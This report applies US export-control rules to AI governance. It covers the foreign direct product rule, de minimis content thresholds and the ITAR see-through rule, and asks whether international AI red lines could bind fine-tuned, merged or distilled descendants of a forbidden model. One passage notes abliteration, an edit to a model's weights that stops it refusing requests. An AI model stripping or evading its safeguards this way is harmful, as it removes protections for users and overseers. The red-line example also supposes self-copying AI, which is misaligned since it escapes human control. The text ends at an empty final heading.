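# Export control rules for derived items as precedents for binding fine-tuned and distilled AI models

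## What export controls, derived models and AI red lines are

Export controls are laws a state uses to restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and know-how to other countries. Most apply to the item that crosses the border. Some also cover things that people abroad make with or from the state's technology, so a factory in one country may need another government's permission to sell its own product. Such rules are a possible precedent for governing AI models derived from forbidden ones. States may one day agree to forbid certain kinds of AI model, and by the time anyone discovers a forbidden model, other people may have made further models from it.

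Suppose that a group of states, including the United States, Singapore and Brazil, has prohibited AI models that can copy themselves onto other computers without permission. A developer in California trained a large language model and sold a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to a firm in Singapore. That firm trained the model further on insurance claims and now sells the result. A firm in Brazil never received the weights, but it paid for access to the model over the internet, collected half a million of its answers and trained a new model on them. Inspectors then establish that the Californian model can copy itself, and the developer has to withdraw it. Does the finding also apply to the insurance model in Singapore, or to the new model in Brazil? Nobody has tested either of them for self-copying, and the Brazilian firm can point out that its model contains none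 of the Californian model's weights.

Below, the Californian model is the *original model* and the other two are *derived models*. A derived model is one made by altering another model's weights, combining them with other weights, or training on its outputs.

### The vocabulary of export control

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on civilian items with possible military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs them. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nearly everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR", as is nearly everything of US origin, wherever it is. The rules also cover some foreign-made items that have a specified connection to US parts, technology or equipment. The main exclusions are public information and items that another agency alone controls, such as munitions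 under the State Department.

An item that is subject to the EAR is within BIS's jurisdiction, but BIS warns readers that this does not necessarily mean a licence is required. A pencil in an Ohio shop is subject to the EAR, yet its owner can post it to most of the world without a licence. Whether a transaction needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Even when a licence would otherwise be required, a licence exception may allow the sender to go ahead without applying if they meet its conditions.

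The Commerce Control List determines how an item is classified. Each entry on the list has a code, the Export Control Classification Number. For instance, 4E091 covers certain AI model weights, with the 4 standing for computers and the E for technology. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry, such as the pencil, is labeled EAR99.

Three kinds of movement can require a licence, and all of them could apply to the file of weights in the example. Sending it from California to Singapore is an *export*. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California also counts as an export to that person's country, even though nothing leaves the United States. If the Singapore firm forwarded the file to an office in Vietnam, that would be a *re-export*, a movement from one foreign country to another. If the firm gave the file to a neighbour in Singapore, or put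 it to a different use there, that would be an *in-country transfer*. A later holder abroad, who may never have dealt with an American, therefore still needs whatever licence the item requires.

Technology and software are usually no longer subject to the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting them on an open website is enough. However, BIS still controls certain encryption software after publication, as well as files that a machine tool can read directly to produce a firearm. These exceptions matter for AI because many developers post their weights for anyone to download.

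### How one model comes from another

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. The program converts text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training sets the weights by running the program on examples and adjusting every weight slightly to make the right continuation more probable. Anyone with a copy of the file and a large enough computer can run the model.

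*Fine-tuning* continues the same training on additional data, normally far less than the original training used. The Singapore firm did this with its insurance claims. A weight of 0.1372 might become 0.1379, and billions of such small changes together produce a model that handles claims well. Some practitioners leave the original weights as they are and store the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. The adapter contains none of the original weights but is useless without them.

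*Quantisation* makes a model smaller by rounding its weights, with the aim of changing its behaviour as little as possible. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about 4 gigabytes and runs on much cheaper hardware, but each weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.02 apart, 0.1372 becomes 0.14. This simple kind of quantisation needs no new data or further training.

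*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models, usually by averaging them. If the same weight is 0.1372 in one model and 0.1290 in another, an equal merge sets it to 0.1331. Merging makes sense only if the models have the same internal layout, and in practice it works best when they come from a common original. A merged model's *lineage*, the chain of models it descends from, has a branch for each parent.

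In *distillation*, one model, the teacher, answers a large number of prompts, and the developer trains another model, the student, to give the same answers. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every fragment of text. Someone with an ordinary paid account usually has only the text itself, as the Brazilian firm did. The student can be smaller than the teacher and have a different layout. Its weights can start as random numbers or come from a third model unrelated to the teacher.

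Fine-tuning, quantisation and merging all start with the original weights and carry them, altered, into the new model. Distillation can do the same if the developer builds the student by cutting down a copy of the teacher, but a student can also learn from a teacher whose weights never left its owner's computers. A rule based on the movement of files would therefore cover the sale to Singapore but not what happened in Brazil.

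In the US, a note to the EAR's rule on foreign-produced model weights already extends entry 4E091 to weights that someone has trained further or modified, such as by fine-tuning or quantisation. The note adds "or other techniques" but does not mention merging or distillation. This wording was still in the regulations in August 2026, but that does not show whether BIS enforces it.

### AI red lines

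An AI red line is a prohibition, agreed or proposed between states, on a specified AI behaviour, capability or use. The phrase became common largely through the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. They asked governments to reach an international agreement, with enforcement, by the end of 2026.

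The organisers separate red lines on uses, which limit what people may do with AI, from red lines on behaviours, which limit what AI systems may do. They endorse no particular line but give examples. One on uses would prohibit giving an AI system nuclear launch authority. One on behaviours, similar to the example above, would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. Another would prohibit deploying systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction.

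The difference matters for derived models. A ban on delegating launch authority binds a government whichever model it uses, so the model's origin hardly matters. A ban on systems capable of self-replication applies to the systems themselves, so someone has to decide which systems a finding of that capability covers. The campaign's examples do not address this, and the organisers leave exact definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

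No binding international set of red lines existed in early December 2026, weeks before the campaign's deadline. The organisers point to partial measures such as the European Union's AI Act, which bans some applications within the Union, a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights that opened for signature in September 2024, and a 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese leaders that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. None of these is an agreed list of things that no AI model anywhere may do.

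Requests for something stronger increased during the autumn. In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month, 22 political leaders signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", asking UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the call does not specify those thresholds and is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

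The text that comes closest to addressing derived models is the Paris Declaration of 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces it in full and names nine states and nine companies. Developers who signed it acknowledge the risk of people removing a model's safeguards, "including abliteration", which creates a derived model by editing the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. These developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control", which presumably excludes a copy on somebody else's computer. The declaration contains no list of prohibitions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it lacks shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

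Autonomous weapons are the one field in which states have been negotiating over a specific red line for some time, and the outcome was discouraging. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly. But the 128 parties to the UN's convention on certain conventional weapons decide by consensus, and on 21 November they agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028, with its legal force still undecided, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported. Two days later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). On 1 December, UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reported that European ministers were still calling for a global agreement to be launched.

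### Three grounds for reaching a derived thing

If states agree on a red line, they will have to decide how far it extends to models derived from other models. A rule can cover a derived item because of what was used to make it, what it contains, or what it does, and export control law has examples of each.

The EAR can control an item because of what it was made with, what it contains or what it does. Under the foreign direct product rules, an item made abroad can be subject to American control because specified technology, software or equipment was used to make it, even if it contains nothing American. A machine assembled abroad also comes under the EAR if the controlled American parts in it exceed a certain share of its value. Many entries on the Commerce Control List describe items by their technical performance. The entry for computers, for example, uses a measure of processing speed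 called Adjusted Peak Performance, which does not depend on who designed the machine.

BIS often combines these grounds. Its national security rule for foreign-made items applies only if the item derives from certain American technology or software, is of a kind the list controls for national security reasons, and is on its way to one of a specified group of countries. Performance alone would not be enough, because BIS has no jurisdiction over a computer that is in a foreign country and has no American connection, however fast it is. Parties to a treaty would not need such a connection, since each would apply the prohibition on its own territory.

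For the two firms in the example, the outcome depends on which ground the rule uses. The insurance model in Singapore contains the original weights in altered form and was made using the original, so it falls under either of those grounds. The Brazilian model was made with the original's answers but contains none of its weights, so it falls under only the second. Only a test of each model can settle whether it falls under a rule about what models do, because fine-tuning or distillation may have removed the ability to self-copy or left it intact.

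The evidence an inspector needs also changes. To show that a model contains another's weights, the inspector can compare the two files, if both owners hand them over. To show that someone trained it on another model's answers, the inspector has to reconstruct a history from access logs, contracts or traces in the student model's behaviour. A rule about what a model does requires no history. It would also cover a model that could copy itself but that a fourth firm, with no link to California, had trained from scratch. A rule based only on descent would miss that model and could bind a harmless student model in Brazil.

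## The foreign direct product rule and control through the tools that made an item

To cover the Brazilian model without a test of what it can do, a red line has to depend on how the firm made the model. The foreign direct product rule controls items made outside the United States on this basis.

The rule is in section 734.9 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*. It is a family of rules, twelve of which remain after a change in November 2026. Each describes a connection to American technology and adds conditions about the item, its destination, its user or its use. An item that meets the terms of any one of them is subject to the EAR, but its sale may not need a licence.

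### What counts as a direct product

In section 772.1 of the regulations, BIS defines a direct product as the "immediate product" that is "produced directly by the use of technology or software". Processes and services count as well as goods. Technology here means know-how, such as blueprints or manufacturing instructions, not the machines built with it. If a company follows an American firm's instructions to make a chip, the chip is a direct product of those instructions. A phone that contains the chip is not, because the instructions were used to make the chip, not the phone.

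As worded, the definition sets no minimum for how much the technology must have contributed, so a chip could be a direct product of American instructions even if the factory's own engineers had worked out most of the other steps. The definition also sets no time limit on the connection.

Section 734.9 uses the definition in two ways, which can be called the *technology route* and the *plant route*. On the technology route, the foreign item is itself a direct product of specified technology or software. On the plant route, the item comes from a factory outside the United States, and either the whole factory or a "major component" of it is a direct product. A major component is any equipment essential to producing the item. BIS expressly includes testing equipment, so a machine that only checks the finished goods can be a major component.

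Both routes have counterparts in AI. The Brazilian firm trained its model on the original's answers, which resembles the technology route. Another firm might use the original only to grade its own model's answers during training, without copying the original's answers. The original would then resemble a testing machine in a factory.

### One chip by both routes

Suppose a company in Malaysia makes a radio chip using manufacturing instructions from a firm in Texas, and has a buyer in China. To receive the instructions, the company had to promise in writing not to send them, or anything it made directly with them, to certain countries. The national security version of the rule applies to technology that requires such a written assurance.

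The K7 is a direct product of the instructions. If it also matches an entry on the Commerce Control List that BIS controls for national security reasons, it is subject to the EAR when the company ships it to China, one of the destinations this version of the rule covers. This applies even though the K7 has never been in the United States.

Suppose the company stops using the Texan instructions and develops its own process. It etches the K7's circuits with a machine that a Japanese manufacturer built from American blueprints, which also required a written assurance. The machine is a direct product of the blueprints, and it is a major component of the factory because the factory cannot make the K7 without it. The K7 is therefore still subject to the EAR when it is shipped to China. The factory may have 500 other machines with no American connection, but the rule has no test for weighing them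 against this one.

Whether the rule applies can depend on the type of American input. On the plant route, the national security version counts machines made with specified technology but not machines made only with American software. If the Japanese manufacturer had used American design software and no American blueprints, this version would not cover the K7. Several newer versions count software on both routes.

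BIS applied the plant route in June 2026, when it penalised the German company Bosch over sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and its affiliates. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that two Bosch subsidiaries in Germany had made sensors and automotive software using chip-making equipment and microcontrollers. This equipment was the direct product of American technology or software, and BIS treated it as a major component of the plants. Bosch therefore needed American licences for products it had made in Germany. The software is the closer parallel to AI because it shows that BIS applies the plant route to files as well as physical goods.

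### The conditions beyond origin

Using American technology to make an item does not by itself bring the item under the EAR. The national security version of the rule would not apply if the K7's buyer were in France, so whether the same chip is subject to the EAR can depend on where it is shipped. That version would not apply to any buyer if the chip were too simple to match a national security entry.

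Some versions of the rule require the product to be of the same kind as the technology. The version for the "600 series", the military items on the Commerce Control List, covers a foreign product made with American technology or software for such items only if the product is also a listed military item. If a factory used American know-how for armoured vehicles to make tractors, this version would not cover the tractors.

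The Entity List versions have a different structure. The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk, and numbered footnotes mark some of them for special treatment. The version for footnote 1, which marks Huawei and its affiliates, covers any kind of item, including items not on the Commerce Control List. It also starts from a broader range of technology. BIS's table for exporters, *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), lists 16 qualifying entries for electronics, computing and telecommunications technology or software as of August 2024. By August 2026 there were 24.

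This version covers fewer customers. It applies only if there is knowledge that a footnote 1 company is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into, or help to make, something such a company produces, buys or orders. Suppose the Malaysian company uses its Japanese machine to make a simple chip that matches no entry, and sells it to a distributor in France. The national security version cannot apply, because neither the chip nor the destination qualifies. But the footnote 1 version can apply if the company knows that the chip will go into equipment that Huawei has ordered.

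The table compares eight of the twelve versions.

| Version | What the foreign item must be | Destination, user or use |
|---|---|---|
| National security | An item that BIS controls for national security reasons | Specified country groups, which include China, Russia and Cuba |
| 600 series | A listed military item | A wider set of country groups |
| Entity List, footnote 1 | Any item | A transaction with a marked company, or a part or equipment that it makes, buys or orders |
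| Russia and Belarus | Any item on the Commerce Control List or two further lists | Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea, or the production of listed items there or for them |
| Supercomputers | Any item | A supercomputer in China or Macau, or parts for one |
| Advanced computing | Specified advanced chips, computers and related technology | Anywhere |
| Chip-making equipment | Specified machines | Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China |
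| Entity List, footnote 5 | A broader range of chip-making machines | A marked company, or an advanced chip factory in Macau or an embargoed country |

Of the twelve versions, eight cover only certain classes of item and four cover any item. Only the advanced computing version applies to every destination, and it covers a short list of products. BIS has not written a version that controls items solely because of their origin, regardless of the type of item, the customer or the destination. A red line that bound every descendant of a forbidden model would therefore go further than this precedent. To stay within the precedent, states would need to add a second condition, such as the student model exceeding a certain size or the firm offering it to the public.

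### How many generations the rule covers

The wording of section 734.9 lets a reader count generations from the American know-how, although the section does not use the word "generation". The technology route covers one generation, from the know-how to the K7. The plant route covers two, from the know-how to the etching machine and then from the machine to the K7 it makes.

The rule usually does not cover items made through a longer chain. Suppose the Malaysian factory etches the K7 with a Korean company's machine, and only the Korean company used the Japanese machine, to make parts for its own machine. The K7 is then three steps from the American blueprints. The Korean machine is not a direct product of the blueprints, so the plant route does not apply. The rule also does not cover a router that contains a K7, unless the router qualifies through the way its own maker produced it. The footnote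 1 version may prevent the Malaysian company from selling a chip for use in Huawei's router, but it controls the chip rather than the router.

BIS extended the rule in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. Under the versions for chip-making equipment and for footnote 5 companies, a machine can now qualify because it contains something made in a factory whose major component is a direct product. According to a note to each version, one integrated circuit is enough. For this purpose, producing a circuit includes assembling, testing and packaging it.

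A hypothetical Korean company builds a $20 million machine that deposits thin films on silicon wafers. The machine uses no American know-how, but it contains a $5 controller chip that a factory in Taiwan tested on equipment made with listed American technology. If the machine is one of the specified types and its buyer is in China, it is subject to the EAR. It is three steps removed from the American know-how, which was used to make the test equipment, which tested the chip, which went into the machine. The "contains" wording sets no minimum share of the machine's value. Since few modern machines work without chips, the wording could cover most of the specified equipment made anywhere.

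Even this wording does not automatically extend to chips that someone later makes on the film machine. To use the plant route again, BIS would have to show that the machine was a direct product of American technology or software, and the presence of a covered chip inside it would not establish that.

The chain can continue, though, when the product is itself technology. The national security version starts only from technology or software of US origin, but several newer versions, including the one for advanced computing, accept anything on a specified list that is "subject to the EAR", which can include technology developed abroad. Suppose engineers in India use listed American software to develop a production process for an advanced AI chip. Under the rule as written, their process can come under the EAR as a direct product of the software, and chips made with the process can then be direct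 products of the process. Each new piece of technology can start another step if it also meets the conditions on class and destination.

This part of the rule matters most for AI because any student model can be the next student's teacher, whereas chips do not normally make other chips. Suppose a firm in Chile distils a model from the Brazilian one. If the treaty defined only the Californian original as a starting point and covered only its direct products, it would bind the Brazilian model but not the Chilean one. If the definition also included each covered model, as the advanced computing version can include foreign technology, the treaty would bind the Chilean model and everything later distilled from it.

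### Knowledge, certificates and notice

Nine of the twelve versions apply only if there is "knowledge" of the relevant destination, user or use. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, as well as certainty. It infers such awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. A seller who deliberately avoids asking questions about a suspicious customer may therefore still have knowledge.

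However, the knowledge requirement concerns the item's destination and use. No version of the rule makes coverage depend on whether the seller knows that the item's production relied on American technology. The Malaysian company could honestly believe that its etching machine was entirely Japanese, and the K7 would still be subject to the EAR on its way to China. A buyer of a fine-tuned model is likely to be in a similar position, since the file may come with no reliable account of the models it was derived from.

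Suppliers can pass this information along in certificates. In BIS's model certificate, an authorised official identifies an item and attests, to the best of their knowledge, that it would be subject to the EAR if a later transaction met the conditions of one or more named versions of the rule. Any company in the supply chain can give a certificate to a later company or request one from an earlier company. The model is optional, but a company that relies on a certificate must keep it. The company must also still do its own due diligence, including checking for warning signs.

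Even BIS's form was out of date in August 2026. It omitted both December 2024 versions of the rule that use the "contains" wording, and it understated how many destinations the advanced computing version covered. A company that relied on the form alone could have given its customers an incomplete account. A treaty that relied on similar certificates for models would need someone to update them whenever the prohibited categories changed.

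BIS can also settle doubts by notifying a person that certain foreign-made items are subject to the EAR under section 734.9, and which licence requirements apply. Only two senior officials can give or direct such a notice to a particular person, and BIS must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days. BIS can instead inform everyone at once by amending the regulations. The power appears to be fairly recent, as the heading of the relevant paragraph in BIS's May 2024 copy of the section does not mention it.

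A notice from BIS removes uncertainty for the person who receives it, but under section 734.9 the absence of a notice does not excuse an exporter from the other requirements. Companies still have to trace their products' origins, and BIS can intervene when it has information that they lack. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement if, for example, it had a developer's access logs and the owner of a student model did not.

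BIS also presumes that certain advanced chips belong in a controlled entry for data-centre chips when the factory that makes or packages them wants to export them. The factory has to overcome this presumption in one of the ways BIS allows. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) reports that BIS narrowed these options in November 2026, depending on where the chip's designer or its ultimate parent company is located. The presumption concerns what the chip is, so it does not help prove what someone used to make it.

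### From one prohibition to twelve versions

The rule's Cold War background still shows in its national security version, whose destinations largely overlap with the "controlled countries" that the Commerce Department designates under a 1980 executive order, among them China, North Korea, Russia and most of the other former Soviet republics. The rule entered the present regulations in 1996 as the third general prohibition in Part 736, which BIS added that year. *General Prohibition No. 3*, a plain-language BIS guide in a copy from December 2020, describes both the technology route and the plant route, and a written assurance was already one of the conditions.

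The Huawei version of the rule first appeared in 2020. It kept the two routes but used them to target a particular customer, regardless of the product. In August 2020, BIS revised Part 736 for the last time before moving the rule. On 3 February 2022, it brought the versions together in a new section 734.9. BIS moved the definition of a direct product to section 772.1.

BIS soon used the same structure against whole countries. It published a version for Russia on 3 March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and extended it to Belarus on 8 March. It added a version for Iran in February 2023.

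The chip versions began with the first rule on advanced computing, which BIS released on 7 October 2022, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and Chinese organisations marked with footnote 4. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them from 17 November 2023. The December 2024 rule added the two versions for chip-making equipment.

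In January 2025, BIS extended the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule to all destinations. Until then, it had mainly covered companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, and three groups of countries, with exceptions for close allies. The change was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and formally did so on 19 November 2026, but Morrison Foerster points out that the new rule keeps the worldwide scope. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes the version for model weights, along with entry 4E091.

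In September 2025, BIS decided to extend restrictions on Entity List companies to firms in which they hold at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. The Entity List versions of the foreign direct product rule would have applied to sales to those firms too. BIS suspended the change that November during trade negotiations with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

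The November 2026 rule also regulates the use of the tools. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts providing such access after receiving the chips. This lets BIS intervene before anyone has trained a model, without having to establish afterwards which chips produced it.

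## Content thresholds and control through what an item contains

The insurance model in Singapore could come under a red line simply because it contains the original's weights in altered form. BIS controls many foreign products on the same basis, if controlled American content exceeds a certain share of their value. This share is called the *de minimis threshold*, from the Latin term for minor matters.

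### The formula and its two levels

BIS sets the thresholds in section 734.4 of the regulations. To find the American share of a product, BIS tells manufacturers in a supplement to make this calculation:

US share (%) = 100 × value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made item

If the share is at or below the threshold, the item is not subject to the EAR on this ground, although the foreign direct product rule may still cover it. The threshold is 10 percent for items going to Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which include Iran and Cuba, and generally 25 percent for items going anywhere else, including China and Russia.

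Suppose a Swiss company sells a laboratory instrument for $50,000. The instrument contains an American sensor that cost $9,000 and would need a licence to go to India or Iran on its own. The American share is 18 percent. The company can send the instrument to India without considering the EAR further, because the share is below the 25 percent threshold. If the buyer is in Iran, the instrument is subject to the EAR, because the share is above the 10 percent threshold that applies there, and the company has to find out whether the sale needs a licence.

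Only *controlled* content counts, meaning parts that would need a licence if they were shipped separately to the product's destination. If the instrument also contains $4,000 of basic American chips that need a licence for Iran but not for India, the share rises to 26 percent for Iran and stays at 18 percent for India. The destination affects both the threshold and which parts count towards it.

Whether a component counts as controlled content can also depend on where the finished product is made. In an example from ArentFox Schiff's *De Minimis Calculations*, a basic American chip in a product bound for Russia counts if the product was made in China but not if it was made in Finland, because Finland belongs to a group of countries with an exemption.

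By contrast, the customer's identity does not affect the calculation. BIS applies its rules on customers and uses only after the calculation has shown that an item is subject to the EAR.

BIS uses the fair market value of the American parts where the manufacturer makes the product, but the fair market value of the product where the manufacturer sells it. If the same instrument sold for only $34,000 in India, the sensor would account for about 26 percent of its value, and the instrument would be subject to the EAR without any change to its design. The value of a software product includes an estimate of all future sales, so a company's sales forecast can affect whether the EAR applies.

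This method would be hard to use for AI models, since many developers give their weights away and a free model has no sales value to divide by. States that wanted a content threshold for derived models would need another measure, such as how much each parent model's weights contribute to a merged model.

### Products with no threshold

For some products, any amount of the relevant American content is enough. These are some of the main cases in section 734.4.

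| Foreign-made item | American content that brings it under the EAR | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Any item | Listed military or spacecraft items, apart from some minor parts | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China |
| Specified chip-making machines | One integrated circuit of a listed kind | Macau or an arms-embargoed country, with exclusions |
| High-performance computers | Controlled semiconductors other than memory chips | A group of countries that BIS calls Computer Tier 3 |
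| Encryption technology | Controlled encryption technology | Anywhere |
| Certain engine technology | Specified technology for the hottest parts of gas turbine engines | Anywhere |

The entry for chip-making machines complements the foreign direct product rule. If the $5 chip in the Korean film machine were American, section 734.4 could also bring the machine under the EAR.

BIS applies no content threshold to certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, when they are going to be used for specified advanced chips. It makes an unusual exception if the country that first exported the machine already has it on its own control list. Japan added such equipment to its list in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. A treaty could contain a similar provision, so that one state would not pursue a derived model if another party was already enforcing the prohibition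 against it.

### What counts as incorporated

An American part counts towards the threshold only if the foreign product incorporates it. To be incorporated under the supplement, the part must be essential to the product's functioning, customarily included in its sale and re-exported with it. The sensor in the Swiss instrument meets all three conditions, but a spare sensor that the company posts to a customer a year later does not. The spare remains subject to the EAR as an American item in its own right.

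Software can count as content even if it is not physically inside the product. A printer driver, for example, usually comes with the printer, but the customer installs it on a computer. Since 2008, BIS has allowed manufacturers to count such "bundled" software in the calculation for the hardware, but only if it is in the least sensitive categories. BIS's *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008) explains that some of the more sensitive software can enhance the capabilities of equipment that BIS controls for the same reasons. Upgrades and copies for additional users count as separate exports, so the threshold does not exempt them.

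Technology and source code that a company uses only to design or produce foreign goods or software do not count as incorporated in them. If the Swiss company designed its instrument from American drawings worth $1 million, the drawings would add nothing to the American share. The foreign direct product rule determines whether using the drawings brings the instrument under the EAR.

A red line that used the same test would treat the two derived models differently. Every copy of the insurance model contains weights from the original and cannot work without them. The Brazilian firm used the original's answers only to produce its model, much as the Swiss company used the drawings, so the answers would not count as content.

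Under BIS's *second incorporation principle*, when a foreign manufacturer builds another foreign company's finished product into its own, the American components in the first product do not count towards the American share of the second. If an Italian company puts an American chip into a flight data recorder and a French company installs the recorder in an aircraft, the chip counts towards the recorder's American share but not the aircraft's.

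The principle applies only if the first product is a "discrete product". Pillsbury's *Commerce Department Clarifies Second Incorporation Rule* quotes a September 2009 BIS opinion on how to recognise one. A purchase between unrelated companies, or regular sales of the product on its own, can be evidence that it is discrete. If the French company had chosen the chips or helped to design the recorder, BIS would probably treat the recorder as an unfinished part of the aircraft, and the chip would still count.

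BIS explained that foreign buyers typically have little or no way to find out how much American content a foreign product contains. Someone who downloads a merged model with an incomplete description is in a similar position. However, Mondaq's *BIS Issues Guidance on Second Incorporation Principle Under De Minimis Rule* advises caution because the principle does not appear in the text of the EAR.

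### When an item becomes foreign-made

The thresholds apply only to foreign-made items, and BIS does not accept that finishing an American item abroad necessarily makes it foreign.

From 2020, Applied Materials, a Californian manufacturer of chip-making equipment, needed licences to supply the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. It partly built machines for SMIC at a site in Massachusetts, then shipped them with nearly all the remaining parts to its South Korean subsidiary, which completed and tested them before sending them to China. The company's trade staff reasoned that the work in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines, in the customs-law sense, making them foreign products outside the EAR.

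BIS disagreed, and in February 2026 it announced a settlement of about $252 million, the maximum the law allowed. Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026) explains that BIS treated the machines as American throughout because little or none of the material added in South Korea came from outside the United States, so the American share was irrelevant. The firm adds that the reach of this reasoning is unclear, for instance when a foreign factory supplies some of the key parts itself.

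The Singapore firm did something similar when it bought a complete model and trained it further. The insurance claims it trained on are a foreign contribution, but every weight it adjusted came from California. A regulator applying BIS's reasoning might treat the result as the original model with extra work done on it, in which case a content threshold would not protect the firm.

### Technology that keeps its origin

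BIS treats know-how more strictly than physical parts. In its *Interpretations*, it says that a bearing built into a machine before shipment "loses its identity as a bearing", so the exporter must then consider the controls on the machine. BIS treats other normal components the same way, unless someone has built them in to evade a licence requirement.

American technology, on the other hand, keeps its origin when someone abroad combines it with other technology. BIS's *Interpretations related to exports of technology and software* (section 770.3) states that if engineers abroad prepare "any subsequent or similar technical data" that is based on American technology or uses it, their work is subject to the EAR in the same manner as the original, including its licence requirements. The passage exempts only work within the de minimis thresholds.

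If engineers in Milan use American drawings of a pump to prepare drawings for a new pump, their drawings can need the same licences as the American ones. The provision covers data for designing, building, operating or maintaining equipment. It has no limit on the number of generations, so the American contribution may still count if a second team bases its drawings on the Milan team's. American software also still counts as American when someone incorporates it into or mixes it with foreign software, subject to the same thresholds.

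The title of section 770.3 refers only to exports to Country Group D:1, which includes China and Russia. But section 734.4, which applies to all destinations, cites section 770.3 for the principles on mixed technology and software.

Section 734.4 also uses broader language for technology than for goods. It applies the 10 and 25 percent levels to foreign technology "commingled with or drawn from" controlled American technology. "Drawn from" could presumably cover a manual that an engineer wrote after studying American documents, even if the engineer copied no pages.

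A company must send BIS a one-time report before relying on the thresholds for technology. The report describes the foreign technology, its market value and how the company arrived at that value. If BIS does not respond within 30 days, the company can rely on its calculation until BIS tells it otherwise. BIS ended a similar requirement for software in 2008, after reviewing many reports and finding that companies were calculating correctly. It kept the requirement for technology because it had received too few of those reports to judge, and because the scope and value of technology are harder to calculate.

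No threshold applies to the engine technology in the table if someone abroad has "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled" it. An engineer who consults one controlled American drawing of a turbine blade while preparing a new design may therefore bring the new design documents under the EAR, even if the drawing contributed very little. Technology used to produce goods does not count as content of those goods, so the drawing would not count as content of an engine built from the new design.

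Whether a treaty covered derived models would depend largely on which of these approaches it followed. BIS classed model weights as technology in entry 4E091. A red line that used the wording on technology could cover both the Brazilian model, as something "drawn from" the original, and the Chilean model distilled from the Brazilian one, while a red line that used the incorporation test would cover neither.

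### The see-through rule for military items

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons, military components and related data on the US Munitions List. ITAR has no general de minimis threshold. Under the department's *Purpose and Definitions*, listed items "remain subject to this subchapter following incorporation or integration" into an unlisted item, unless the regulations specifically provide otherwise.

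Exporters call this the *see-through rule*. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'* (2020) quotes State Department guidance that a controlled component does "not lose its identity" inside a larger system. A $500 gyroscope from the munitions list would account for only 0.025 percent of the value of a $2 million survey aircraft, but nobody could send the aircraft to another country with the gyroscope inside unless the State Department had approved it or an exemption applied.

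An older State Department paper, the *Jurisdictional Policy Document*, adds that civilian use does not change a defence article's status. The owner can ask the department for a formal ruling on whether an item belongs on the munitions list. Written exceptions also cover certain aircraft and spacecraft parts, which come under the EAR once a manufacturer has integrated them into an item subject to it. According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, which summarise the rules as of October 2015, these parts always count as controlled content.

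A see-through rule would be easiest to apply to a model that uses an adapter, since the original weights remain unchanged in a separate file. It would be harder to apply to a merge. When weights of 0.1372 and 0.1290 are averaged to 0.1331, neither original number remains, and nobody can remove one parent from the merged file as a mechanic could remove the gyroscope. States could still decide that any contribution from a forbidden model triggers the rule, but they would have to say so expressly, because it would be unclear whether the forbidden model had kept its identity.

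### The exit through publication

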